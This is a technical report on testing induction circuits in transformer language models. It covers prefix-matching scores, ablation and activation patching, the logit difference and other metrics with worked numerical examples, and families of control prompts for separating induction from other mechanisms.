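# Testing induction circuits in transformers: logit differences and control baselines

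## Induction heads and the problem of proving what they do

An induction head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. It continues patterns from earlier in the input. If the text contains A B and A later appears again, the induction head makes the model more likely to predict B next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described these heads in very small models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that they might account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets more text.

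Induction heads matter to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, partly because researchers can state their supposed function exactly. It is much harder to show that a particular head in a model performs that function, and that the model's predictions depend on it.

### How a transformer arrives at a prediction

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, for how well it fits as the next token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

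Between input and logits, the model keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each position. The vector starts as a representation of the token at that position, and each layer reads it and adds to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. It does no processing of its own, but it lets later layers read what earlier layers wrote. Attention layers move information between positions, while MLP layers work on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into logits.

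Each attention layer contains several heads, which run in parallel and add their outputs to the stream independently. In the notation of Elhage and colleagues, slightly simplified, the output of a head at position $i$ is

$$h_i = W_O W_V \sum_{j \le i} A_{i,j}\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ is the share of position $i$'s attention that goes to position $j$. The shares add up to one, and the head computes them by comparing a "query" vector from position $i$ with a "key" vector from each position $j$. A better match earns a larger share. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head reads from those positions and what it writes.

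A head therefore uses separate weights to determine where it attends and what it copies, so it can attend to the right position without copying anything useful from it.

### The circuit on "Harry Potter ... Harry"

Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter", then some other words, then "Harry" again, with each name a single token. To predict "Potter" by induction, a head at the second "Harry" has to find the earlier "Potter". In a one-layer model it cannot, because it can compare only the vectors at the two positions, and the initial vector for "Potter" contains no information about the word before it. A head in an earlier layer has to add that information, so the circuit takes two steps.

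1. At the position of "Potter", a previous-token head attends one place back, to the first "Harry". It writes into the residual stream at "Potter" a mark that amounts to "the token before this one was Harry".
2. In a later layer, at the second "Harry", the induction head forms a query for "Harry". The key at "Potter" now carries the mark, so query and key match, and most of the head's attention goes to "Potter". The copying part of the head then writes the identity of that token into the stream at the second "Harry", which raises the logit of "Potter".

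According to Elhage and colleagues, an induction head works by computing its keys from tokens shifted back by one. When the current token has not appeared earlier, the induction heads in their model attend to the first token and do almost nothing. They also warn that anyone who looks only at the induction head's attention pattern will miss the previous-token head, which the induction head depends on entirely.

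Some models may reach the same result through a different mechanism. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that in GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, an earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and passes on their positions, and the induction head then moves each position forward by one.

"Harry Potter" is a poor prompt for testing induction, though, because a model trained on text about him can produce "Potter" after "Harry" without using the context. Elhage and colleagues describe a direct path from the current token to the logits that stores such pairings, for example "Barack" and "Obama". To rule this out, they drew tokens at random and repeated the whole sequence. Learned pairings don't help predict the repeated tokens, and the induction heads still attended to the right positions.

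### The prefix-matching score

Olsson and colleagues turned this test into a number for every head. They generated 25 random tokens, repeated the sequence four times, and averaged the attention that each repeated token paid to the token after its earlier occurrences. Later work mostly uses two copies. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, give the formula for a sequence of $N$ tokens followed by a copy of itself. With $k$ counting the tokens of the sequence, it comes to

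$$I = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} a_{N+k,\,k+1}$$

where $a_{i,j}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$. With four tokens the input is A B C D A B C D. For $k=1$ the formula takes the attention from position 5, the second A, to position 2, the first B, where an induction head should look. The sum leaves out the last token, because in the first copy nothing but the start of the second copy follows it.

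A head that always puts all its attention in the right place scores 1. With $N=50$, the length used in *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026), a head that spreads its attention evenly over all positions so far would score about 0.014, so even a middling score is far above that baseline.

But the prefix-matching formula contains only attention weights, so it doesn't measure what a head writes or what later layers do with that output. Olsson and colleagues compute a separate copying score, which runs from −1 to 1 and records how far the head's direct output raises the logit of the attended token compared with others. The two scores can differ widely. In a 40-layer model, one head had a prefix-matching score of 0.85 and a copying score of only 0.20. In models of more than 16 layers, a few heads scored well on prefix matching and negatively on copying, meaning that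 they attend to the token induction would predict and then lower its logit.

A head that does both things may still matter little, since other heads can do the same work. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ranks heads by their attention on repeated random blocks and disables the top five in each of several models. This removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain that the paper uses to measure the capability, depending on the model. In the model with the smallest loss, the five heads that looked most like induction heads were nearly dispensable as a group.

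*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues instead that a high prefix-matching score is enough to flag induction heads. It bases this on earlier pruning work, which suggested that nearly all heads copy to some degree, so a copying score separates them poorly. That may well be right for labelling heads, but neither score shows whether the model relies on them, because one can compute both without intervening on the model.

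### Two definitions under one name

The term "induction head" has two meanings, and confusing them causes much misunderstanding. Olsson and colleagues adopted a behavioural definition, under which an induction head is any head that shows both prefix matching and copying on repeated random tokens. They chose it because analysing weights becomes much harder in large models with MLPs. The mechanistic definition goes back to the 2021 paper and refers to a two-step arrangement in which a previous-token head feeds the keys of a later head. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a post by an interpretability researcher, points out that a head that fits the mechanism will also show the behaviour, but the behaviour alone does not establish the mechanism. The post also notes that the glossary by Neel Nanda, a co-author of both Anthropic papers, sensibly uses "induction head" for the behaviour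 and "induction circuit" for the mechanism.

Even in two-layer models, the simple mechanism explains only part of what induction heads do. In a replication contributed to the 2022 paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the heads' real attention with idealised versions and measured how much of the harm from removing each head they undid. The idealised previous-token head recovered 99%. The idealised induction head, which attended only to exact matches and to the first token, recovered about 65%, and a further rule for matching two tokens in a row added 10%. Saanum (2025) also finds heads that take into account what came before the matched token.

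Random tokens are also a narrow test. They remove every regularity of ordinary language, so a head with a richer function may show induction there because nothing else is left for it to do. *Some common confusion about induction heads* reports that two heads in a late layer of GPT-2 small rank in the top tenth on both scores. Yet in the circuit they are best known for, these heads copy a person's name to the end of a sentence, using information that other induction heads help supply.

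The test can also miss relevant heads. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 on ordinary text and found a head that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The head matches line endings by sound, then copies as a literal induction head would. A score that requires the same token to occur twice does not count this behavior.

### Ablation and activation patching

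To find out whether a model relies on a head, researchers have to interfere with it. In an ablation they replace the head's output with an uninformative value, run the rest of the model as usual, and see what it has lost. The simplest replacement is zero, though the choice of value can change the result. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which calls the prefix-matching score observational, adds a test of this kind. The model receives a random pattern A B C, some filler, and then A B again, so that C is the right continuation. The contribution of head $h$ is

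$$\Delta_h = \ell_{\text{clean}}(C) - \ell_{\text{ablated}}(C)$$

that is, the logit of C in the intact model minus its logit when the head's output is zero. A positive value means that the head was helping. Olsson and colleagues regarded their own ablations in small models as by far their strongest evidence.

Activation patching replaces the head's output with its output on a different prompt. Suppose the clean prompt is "Harry Potter ... Harry" and the corrupted prompt is "Harry Smith ... Harry". A researcher runs the model on the clean prompt, stores one head's output at the final "Harry", and inserts it at the same point in a run on the corrupted prompt. If the model now leans towards "Potter", which appears nowhere in the corrupted prompt, the head's output must have carried information about which name appeared earlier. She can also patch from corrupted to clean and see whether the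 preference for "Potter" falls. The inserted value is at least one that the model produces, which is often untrue of zero. A comment under *Some common confusion about induction heads* describes a related test on GPT-2 small, in which researchers replaced the distant context in a head's input with unrelated text. They found heads that depend heavily on context but score low on induction.

### Three explanations for one fall

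Suppose a researcher ablates a head with a high score and the logit of "Potter" drops. The head may perform induction, or it may do something more general that also applies to this prompt, such as copying any name that has appeared in the text. Or removing the head may have lowered the logit only because any disturbance of that size at that point in the network would. For example, Olsson and colleagues describe how removing a head can shift the input to an MLP layer far enough to "break" neurons there, even if the head had no meaningful role. Finding no effect is just as ambiguous, since an MLP mechanism that draws on two heads may work reasonably well with one.

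Three comparisons help to separate these explanations.

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a drop in one logit means little by itself. Researchers therefore compare the logit of the correct token with that of a control token, for example "Potter" with "Smith". If an ablation lowers both logits equally, the model's preference between the two names has not changed.

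Suppose a prompt contains "Harry Potter" and ends in "Susan", which has not appeared earlier in the text. A head that only performs induction has no earlier token to match, so it should be inactive, and ablating it should do very little harm to the model's predictions. If ablation does a lot of harm, that is evidence against the claim that the head only performs induction, but it doesn't show whether the head has a broader function or the ablation itself is destructive.

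One control is to apply the same intervention to heads outside the candidate circuit. Bajaj and colleagues did this in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using prompts of 500 words in random order followed by a repeat of one of them. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probability of the word that had followed the repeated one was 0.00417 with the single highest-scoring head ablated and 0.00018 with the top hundred ablated. Ablating a hundred random heads, drawn from outside the 300 highest-scoring, raised that probability in every model except the base version of Gemma, so the loss of a hundred heads does not by itself explain the fall. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* also draws its random heads from the same layers as the candidates, in case those layers are more sensitive to damage than the rest of the network.

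## The logit difference, worked through with numbers

Bajaj and colleagues judged their ablations by the probability of a single word. Much of the research on circuits uses the logit difference instead, which compares two possible next tokens. For a prompt $x$, a true token $t$ and a control token $c$, it is

$$\mathrm{LD}(x) = \ell_t(x) - \ell_c(x)$$

where $\ell$ stands for a token's logit at the last position of the prompt. If a model gives "Potter" a logit of 12 after the second "Harry" and gives "Smith" a logit of 7, the logit difference is 5.

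### What a logit difference of 5 means

The softmax gives a token $w$ the probability $p_w = e^{\ell_w} / \sum_v e^{\ell_v}$, where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Both tokens share that sum, so it cancels in their ratio:

$$\frac{p_t}{p_c} = e^{\ell_t - \ell_c} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \log\frac{p_t}{p_c} = \mathrm{LD}$$

The logit difference is therefore the log-odds of the true token against the control token. At a value of 5, "Potter" is about 148 times as probable as "Smith". At 0, the two are equally probable, and each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The logit difference depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it would be 5 whether the model gave "Potter" 90% or 0.9%, provided that "Potter" was still about 148 times as probable as "Smith".

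This algebra holds for any two tokens, whether or not either is correct. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) uses it to measure a model's preference between "various" and "successful" after long strings of Bs and Cs, where neither word is correct. In an induction test, the earlier text determines which token is correct.

A constant $k$ added to every logit cancels too, since $(\ell_t + k) - (\ell_c + k) = \ell_t - \ell_c$. So does the effect of a component that raises only some logits, as long as it raises these two equally. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give the example of a head that boosts every name. Such a head may be important to the model, but it doesn't favor one name over another, so its effect cancels in the logit difference. The logit of the true name alone would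 include that effect, and the name's probability might too.

### Dividing the logit difference among heads

The logit difference splits into a sum because the residual stream is one. Before converting the stream into logits, most models apply layer normalisation, which centres the vector at each position and divides it by the standard deviation of its entries. The logit of each token is then the dot product of the result with a vector for that token, its unembedding vector. Write $d$ for the unembedding vector of the true token minus that of the control token, and $v_i$ for the output of component $i$ at the last position. Then

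$$\mathrm{LD} = \frac{1}{\sigma} \sum_i \langle v_i, d \rangle + b$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $b$ is a constant that does not depend on the prompt. (The formula folds the centring and the learned scale of the normalisation into the unembedding vectors.) If $\sigma$ is 2 and the output of one head has a dot product of 6 with $d$, that head directly contributes 3 points.

The sum is exact for a given run, but ablating a head would not lower the logit difference by exactly that head's share. Removing the head changes $\sigma$, which rescales every other contribution, and it also changes the outputs of later layers that read from the head. Li and colleagues compared summed contributions with the effects of intervention in Pythia-410M, an open model with 24 layers of 16 heads, using 500 sets of heads for each of four ways of ordering their Bs and Cs. The correlations were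 0.84 to 0.92 for ablation and 0.76 to 0.88 for patching. That is good enough for shortlisting heads, which Li and colleagues then test by intervention.

Additivity also makes the logit difference a consistent measure of a component's effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, imagine a component that always subtracts 1 from the logit of any name that has already appeared twice. This shifts the logit difference by 1 in favour of the other name whatever the logits were before, but the change in probability depends on those earlier logits.

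### Six measures of the same damage

In a toy vocabulary of three tokens, the intact model gives "Potter", "Smith" and "said" logits of 12, 7 and 6. We compare three separate changes to this model. Ablating the candidate head lowers the "Potter" logit to 8 and leaves the others unchanged. A disturbance unrelated to induction shrinks all three logits to 60% of their original values. Another such disturbance lowers all three by 4.

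| Measure | Intact | Head ablated | All logits at 60% | All logits lowered by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Potter" | 12 | 8 | 7.2 | 8 |
| Logit of "Smith" | 7 | 7 | 4.2 | 3 |
| Logit difference | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Probability of "Potter" | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Log-probability of "Potter" | −0.01 | −0.41 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| "Potter" ranks first | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| KL divergence from intact model | 0 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0 |

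The logit of "Potter" on its own is the least reliable row. It falls by 4 in the last column, where the predictions have not changed, and it falls further under the shrinkage than under the ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda call it a somewhat unprincipled measure for this reason, though they find it often works in practice.

Probability depends exponentially on the logits. With two tokens, raising the logit difference from 0 to 2 raises the probability of the correct token from 50% to 88%, while raising it from 5 to 7 raises the probability only from 99.3% to 99.9%. The same contribution from a head can therefore look large or negligible, depending on the starting logit difference. Probability also cannot fall below zero, so researchers who measure it can miss a head that works against the correct token when that token is already improbable. This affects which heads they find in GPT-2 small.

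The log-probability spreads out small probabilities but barely changes once the true token's logit is well above the others. A rise in it is also hard to interpret, since it can come from a higher logit for "Potter" or lower logits for competing tokens.

Accuracy is perfect in every column, although the ablation has cut the odds of "Potter" over "Smith" from 148:1 to 2.7:1. Accuracy changes only when a token changes rank, so it is a poor measure for a model near the floor or the ceiling. Heimersheim and Nanda still consider it suitable for confirming a finished circuit, where the question may be just whether the model gets the answer right.

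The KL divergence compares whole distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P) = \sum_w p^{\text{clean}}_w \log \frac{p^{\text{clean}}_w}{p_w}$$

It is useful when there is no obvious pair of tokens to compare, or when a researcher wants a circuit to reproduce everything the model does. But it increases with any departure from the intact model, even an improvement, and it is affected by changes in tokens irrelevant to the task.

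*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives the usual reasons for using the logit difference, which are that it controls for components that promote both tokens and is linear in the residual stream. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures, since they take little compute compared with running the model, and trusting the logit difference most when the measures disagree. However, the 60% column shows one kind of damage that the logit difference does not remove.

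### Shrinkage, and why starting values matter

Shrinking the logits to 60% of their original values reduces the logit difference from 5 to 3, even if no induction head is involved. A researcher who tested only the target prompts might mistake this drop for a modest induction effect.

Control prompts are supposed to catch it. Suppose the logit difference also starts at 5 on a set of prompts that do not call for induction, perhaps because the model knows the right continuation from training. Ablating the candidate head costs 4 points on the target prompts and 0.2 on the control prompts. The shrinkage costs 2 points on both. The specificity contrast, which is the fall on target prompts minus the fall on control prompts, comes to

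$$4 - 0.2 = 3.8 \qquad\text{for the ablation, and}\qquad 2 - 2 = 0 \qquad\text{for the shrinkage.}$$

This works only because both sets of prompts start at 5. Many prompts without a repeated pattern give the model little reason to prefer the true token, and their logit difference may start at 1. Shrinkage to 60% then costs them 0.4, and the contrast is $2 - 0.4 = 1.6$. The researcher would report an effect specific to induction where there is none. In general, if a disturbance multiplies every logit by $s$, the contrast it produces is

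$$(1 - s)\,(\mathrm{LD}_{\text{target}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{control}})$$

with both values taken from the intact model. It is zero only when they match or when nothing has shrunk.

The best remedy is to choose control prompts whose logit differences start near those of the target prompts. Where that isn't possible, one can also report the falls as percentages. In the example, the shrinkage reduces the logit difference by 40% on both sets, whether the control prompts start at 5 or at 1. The ablation reduces it by 80% on target prompts and by 4% on control prompts that start at 5.

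Proportional falls can mislead in the opposite case. Removing a component that adds 1 point to the logit difference on every prompt lowers a starting value of 5 by 20% and the control prompts' starting value of 1 by 100%, so the component would look far more important to the control prompts. Percentages also become meaningless as the starting value approaches zero. Results should therefore include both absolute and proportional falls, along with the values from the intact model.

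Another possible safeguard is to divide the true token's logit by the highest logit in the vocabulary, as *Failure by Interference* (2025) does when scoring circuits for closing parentheses. This ratio does not change when all logits shrink by the same factor. But it is 1 whenever the true token ranks first, so it would not have shown the effect of the ablation in the table. Adding a constant to every logit can also change the ratio.

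### Induction heads also affect confidence

A model can shrink its logits through the final normalisation. If a component writes a large vector in a direction that hardly affects any logit, the dot products in the formula stay almost the same, but $\sigma$ increases and the logits move closer together. The model becomes less confident, but the ranking of the tokens stays almost the same.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that some neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small work this way. Researchers call them entropy neurons, after the entropy of the predicted distribution, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. The team fixed each neuron at its average value and measured the change in the model's loss twice, once with the normalisation free to respond and once with $\sigma$ frozen at its original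 value. The two results differed substantially for six entropy neurons, but not significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For some of the entropy neurons, the effect with $\sigma$ frozen was only a small fraction of the total. The team also found entropy neurons in several other models, the largest with 7 billion parameters.

To examine induction, Stolfo and colleagues took 100 passages of 100 tokens each from a corpus of web text and followed each with an exact copy. As expected, the model became more accurate and more confident on the second copy. Four of the six entropy neurons changed their average activation substantially there. When the researchers fixed the activation of one of them, neuron 2378 in layer 11, at its lower average from the first copy, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. The neuron had been lowering the model's confidence on text that it could predict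 by copying. Stolfo and colleagues interpret this as hedging, which slightly increases the loss when the model is right but avoids a very large loss when it is confidently wrong.

To test whether induction heads drive this neuron, they disabled the three heads with the highest prefix-matching scores by forcing them to attend only to the first token, where such heads usually attend when they have nothing to match. For comparison, they did the same to six heads from the same two layers that also mostly attend to the first token but have low prefix-matching scores. Disabling the top induction head reduced the neuron's activation considerably. Disabling either of the other two alone made little difference, but disabling all three brought the activation close to its level on the first copy.

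So ablating an induction head in GPT-2 small can change the logit difference in two ways. It removes the head's push towards the true token. It may also make a neuron less active that was shrinking the logits by raising $\sigma$, and the remaining logit difference then grows. Suppose that losing the head's push alone would lower the logit difference from 5 to 3, and that the smaller $\sigma$ then increases it by a fifth, to 3.6. The measured fall is 1.4 instead of 2, so the head looks less important than it was.

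Control prompts without a repetition would not correct for this, because the induction heads have nothing to match there and presumably drive the neuron very little. A better check, adapted from the method Stolfo and colleagues applied to neurons, is to calculate the logit difference after the ablation twice, once as usual and once with $\sigma$ from the intact run. The gap between the two results shows how much of the effect comes from a change of scale at the final normalisation, but it doesn't account for changes of scale in earlier layers.

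### Normalising a patching effect

When researchers patch a head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run, they usually report the effect as a share of the distance between the two runs:

$$E = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Every logit difference here is the logit for "Potter" minus the logit for "Smith". It might be 5 on the clean prompt, "Harry Potter ... Harry", and −5 on the corrupted prompt, "Harry Smith ... Harry". If patching one head raises the difference on the corrupted prompt from −5 to −1, then $E$ is 4/10, or 0.4. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean prompt's logit difference.

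The measured effect is unreliable when the denominator is small. This can happen when the model barely follows the pattern on the clean prompt, or when the corruption barely changes its preference. With a clean value of 0.6 and a corrupted value of 0.4, an incidental shift of 0.1 produces an effect of 0.5. In the Potter example, the same shift produces an effect of 0.01. If the model prefers the true token more on the corrupted prompt than on the clean one, the denominator is negative, and the measured effect of a patch that helps the true token is negative too. *Beyond Patching* (2026) therefore treats the denominator as a result itself, a measure of how much signal there is to explain. It expects the logit difference to be positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one.

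Li and colleagues derive the same point formally. They show that the error in a normalised score is at most the error in the underlying effect divided by the size of the contrast, so a weak contrast magnifies any error. In a scan of four orderings and 256 answer pairs, they treated a condition as evaluable only if the contrast was at least 0.01, and 960 of 1,024 conditions passed. That threshold is lenient, because at a contrast of 0.01 an error of 0.005 is already half the scale. *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) marks prompt pairs with small denominators as unusable, but had none to exclude in the patching runs it reports.

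Averaging before dividing also helps. *A Implies B* (2024), which studies how models solve short logic puzzles, averages the logit differences over its prompts before taking the ratio. For example, if two prompt pairs have denominators of 10 and 0.2, and a patch moves their logit differences by 4 and 0.3, the separate effects are 0.4 and 1.5. Their mean is 0.95, which suggests an almost complete restoration. The ratio of the averages is 2.15/5.1, or 0.42, because the pair with the small denominator now has little weight. But this ratio can hide prompts on which the patch fails, a risk that *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* raises about aggregate scores in general, so the spread across prompts is worth reporting too.

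The effect can fall below 0 or above 1. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library for finding and testing circuits, reports negative ratios without rounding them up to zero, since a negative value means that an intervention has pushed the model below the corrupted baseline. Values above 1 can occur because some heads work against the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a proposed circuit can appear to recover all of the model's performance, or more, if it includes half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones. Li and colleagues deal with this by scoring distance from the target, so that an effect of 1.2 counts as no better than one of 0.8.

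### Choosing the control token

So far we have used "Smith" as the control token without much justification. A slightly longer prompt is "Harry Potter met Susan Jones ... Harry", and its corrupted version is "Harry Smith met Susan Jones ... Harry".

The most common control token is the answer to the corrupted prompt, here "Smith". *Beyond Patching* and *A Implies B* both use it. In the logic puzzles, changing the variable that the question asks about changes the first token of the correct proof, and the logit difference compares the two first tokens. With "Smith" as the control, the experiment tests whether a component carries information about which surname followed "Harry", but not how the component obtained it. Because "Smith" does not occur in the clean prompt, a head that copied every surname in the text would raise the logit of "Potter" but not that of "Smith". Ablating this head would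 therefore reduce the logit difference, as one would expect from ablating an induction head.

With "Jones" as the control, this indiscriminate head raises both logits equally, so its effect cancels out of the difference. The difference then measures the preference for the surname that followed "Harry" over another surname from the same text, which is closer to the definition of induction. However, "Jones" is now part of the context too, and this can affect its logit in other ways. For example, it is nearer the end of the prompt, and another head may boost recent names. Changing the order of the two people across prompts would help balance this out.

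Frequency matters as well. Besides entropy neurons, Stolfo and colleagues describe token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how often the token occurs in text. If an ablation changes the activity of such neurons and thereby adds $\alpha \log f_w$ to the logit of every token $w$ with frequency $f_w$, the logit difference changes by

$$\alpha\,(\log f_t - \log f_c)$$

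If the control token is 100 times as common as the true token and $\alpha = 0.2$, the logit difference falls by 0.9 with no change in what the model has copied. There is no fall if the two tokens are equally common. Stolfo and colleagues do not propose frequency-matched control tokens, but their results are a good reason to use them, particularly since they also found that these neurons affect the entropy of predictions during induction.

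The control can also be a set of tokens, which makes the result less dependent on the oddities of one word. Kowalyshyn and colleagues gave Meta's Llama-3.1-8B long sequences of words produced by random walks on either a grid or a ring. They took the mean logit of the words that could come next on one graph and subtracted the mean logit of those that could come next on the other. This measures a preference for one whole structure over another, so it cannot show whether the model has picked out the one word that followed last time. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a version for grammar that adds up the logits of singular verbs and subtracts those of plural verbs. When logits are summed, the two sets must be the same size to keep the main advantage of a difference, which is that adding the same amount to every logit leaves the result unchanged. With ten singular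 and eight plural verbs, adding 1 to every logit would change the result by 2.

Li and colleagues tested how much the choice of tokens can affect the result. They selected heads in Pythia-410M using the pair "various" and "successful", then measured the model's preference between other pairs on the same kind of prompt. Ablating these heads removed 77% of the effect for "yes" against "no", while ablating heads selected on that pair removed 81%. For "cat" against "dog", the figures were 38% and 64%, and the two sets of heads overlapped little. Heads that matter for one pair of tokens may therefore matter much less for another, even when the prompts follow the same rule.

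If an answer has several tokens, *Beyond Patching* scores only the first. The true and control answers must therefore start with different tokens, because two names with the same first token always have a logit difference of zero.

### Why both logits belong in the results

A fall of 4 in the logit difference can mean that the logit of "Potter" dropped from 12 to 8 while "Smith" stayed at 7. It can also mean that "Potter" stayed at 12 while "Smith" rose from 7 to 11. An induction head should raise the logit of the token it copies, so ablating it should produce the first pattern. In the second, the head seems to have been lowering the logit of "Smith". Components that lower the logits of wrong answers can be important, and *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the correct answer's logit with the mean over all four options of a multiple-choice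 question to include them, but they do not meet the definition of an induction head by doing so.

Examining each logit separately also guards against a false positive that Heimersheim and Nanda consider particularly worrying. On the corrupted prompt, the control token has a much higher logit, perhaps 12 for "Smith" against 7 for "Potter". If a patch carries no information about "Potter" but damages the model, it might shrink both logits to 60%, or 7.2 and 4.2. The logit difference then moves from −5 to −3, and if the clean difference is 5, the normalised effect is 0.2. A patch that made all the logits equal would score 0.5, halfway to full restoration.

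This is visible in the individual logits, because "Potter" has dropped from 7 to 4.2 when a successful patch should have raised it. Comparing logits across runs requires a common zero point, which researchers can set by subtracting the mean logit over the whole vocabulary in each run. TransformerLens, a widely used library for such experiments, does this by default. The probability of "Potter" is a useful second check. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a patch that made all tokens equally likely would give "Potter" a probability of about 0.00002, however much the logit difference had improved.

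## Control prompt families and what each one rules out

The two logits show how an ablation changed a prediction, but not what the head was responding to. To find that out, researchers apply the same ablation to control prompts. But any single control differs from the target prompt in several ways. In a prompt without repetition, for example, no token recurs, there is no earlier pattern to continue, and little in the context favours any one answer. If the ablation harms the prediction on the target but not on this control, any of these differences could be the cause. To narrow the possibilities, researchers use several families of control prompts, each built to test a different explanation.

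### Predictions for four mechanisms

An example target prompt is `A B C D E F A`, where the letters stand for unrelated tokens. An induction circuit should raise the logit of B, which followed A the first time. The control token is D, which also appears in the context.

Three things other than induction could explain the effect of an ablation. A duplicate-token head attends from the second A to the first A, rather than to the token after it, and records that A has occurred before. A general copying head raises the logits of all tokens in the context equally. The third is generic disruption, considered here in its simplest form, where the ablation shrinks every logit by the same factor.

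The table gives the expected change when a researcher ablates each kind of component. Several papers use prompts like these separately, but the grouping is original to this report. Both the grouping and the predictions follow from the definitions above, not from published measurements.

| Family | Example | What is scored | Induction circuit | Duplicate-token head | General copying head | Generic disruption |
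|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | `A B C D E F A` | B against D | falls | no direct change | no change | shrinks |
| No repetition | `G B C D E F A` | B against D | no change | no change | no change | little change, since it starts near 0 |
| Shuffled repeat | `A B C D C B A` | log-probability of D, which comes next | no fall, may rise | same change as on an exact repeat | falls | could go either way |
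| Changed successor | `A D C B E F A` | B against D | rises from a negative value towards 0 | no direct change | no change | shrinks towards 0 |
| Two successors | `A B C A D F A` | mean of B and D against C | falls | no direct change | no change | shrinks |
| Known answer | `G C D E F H P` | Q against R | no change | no change | no change | shrinks as on the target |
| Unrelated task | `7 + 5 =` | 12 against 13 | no change | no change | no change | shrinks |

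In the known-answer row, P might be "Barack", Q "Obama" and R another surname.

The general copying head's effect cancels out in most of these logit differences but is visible in the individual logits. On the no-repetition prompt, ablating this head lowers the logits of both B and D, while ablating an induction circuit lowers neither. This kind of copying may be common, given the pruning results that *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* relies on.

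### Prompts with nothing to match

The no-repetition family is the most obvious control, but it detects almost no generic disruption because its logit difference starts near zero and has little room to fall. The known-answer family can detect such disruption, since an ablation that damages the model generally should also reduce its preference for "Obama" after "Barack".

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* builds a no-repetition control into the target prompt. Each prompt has a start-of-text token, a block of 128 random tokens and an exact copy of the block. The "induction gain" compares the model's predictions on the second block with those on the first, where the model can only guess. Both blocks contain the same tokens, which controls for token frequency. But a disturbance that shrank all the logits would also reduce the gain, so the test still needs a comparison with other heads,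 which the paper makes.

The prediction of "no change" also depends on how one disturbs the head. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) surveyed all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from novels. About 60% of their attention went to "sink" tokens, such as the start-of-text token, which add almost nothing to the output of an idle head. At the two layers tested, spreading a head's sink attention evenly over the last 64 tokens did more damage than setting the head's output to zero. So an intervention that scatters attention can harm predictions on a no-repetition prompt even if the head was idle, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the head does more than induction.

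The same kind of contrast can be made in ordinary language. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) tested Llama 2 7B on sentences in which a repeated item makes sense and on control sentences. Heads that earlier work had identified as induction heads attended to the repeated item in the first set but not in the controls. These attention patterns indicate when the heads engage, but not how much the model's predictions depend on them.

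### Repetition without a repeated pattern

An exact repeat of random tokens activates both duplicate-token heads and induction heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of GPT-2 small, scored heads for both roles on the same sequences. Its duplicate score averages the attention from each token in the second half to its earlier occurrence, 100 positions back. An induction head attends to the token right after that occurrence. Since the prompts are the same, only the attended position distinguishes the two types of head.

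Repeating the tokens in a different order separates the effect of repeating tokens from that of repeating their order. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) follow 60 random tokens with either an exact copy or a random permutation of them. They use these prompts to find small components of GPT-2 small's weight matrices that are more active in the second half than in the first. A component they linked to head 0 of layer 3, a known duplicate-token head, scored highest on the shuffled prompts.

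A component's activity alone cannot settle which function it has, though. In `A B C D C B A`, the earlier A is followed by B, so a simple induction head at the final A attends to B just as it would on the target prompt. But B is the wrong prediction here, because the shuffled block continues with D.

It is therefore better to measure the model's output. The next token is D for both the exact repeat `A B C D A B C` and the shuffled repeat. Ablating an induction circuit should make D much less probable on the exact repeat but not on the shuffled one, where D may even become slightly more probable because the circuit no longer promotes B. Ablating a head that detects only repetition should have about the same effect on both prompts, because the head gets much the same information from each.

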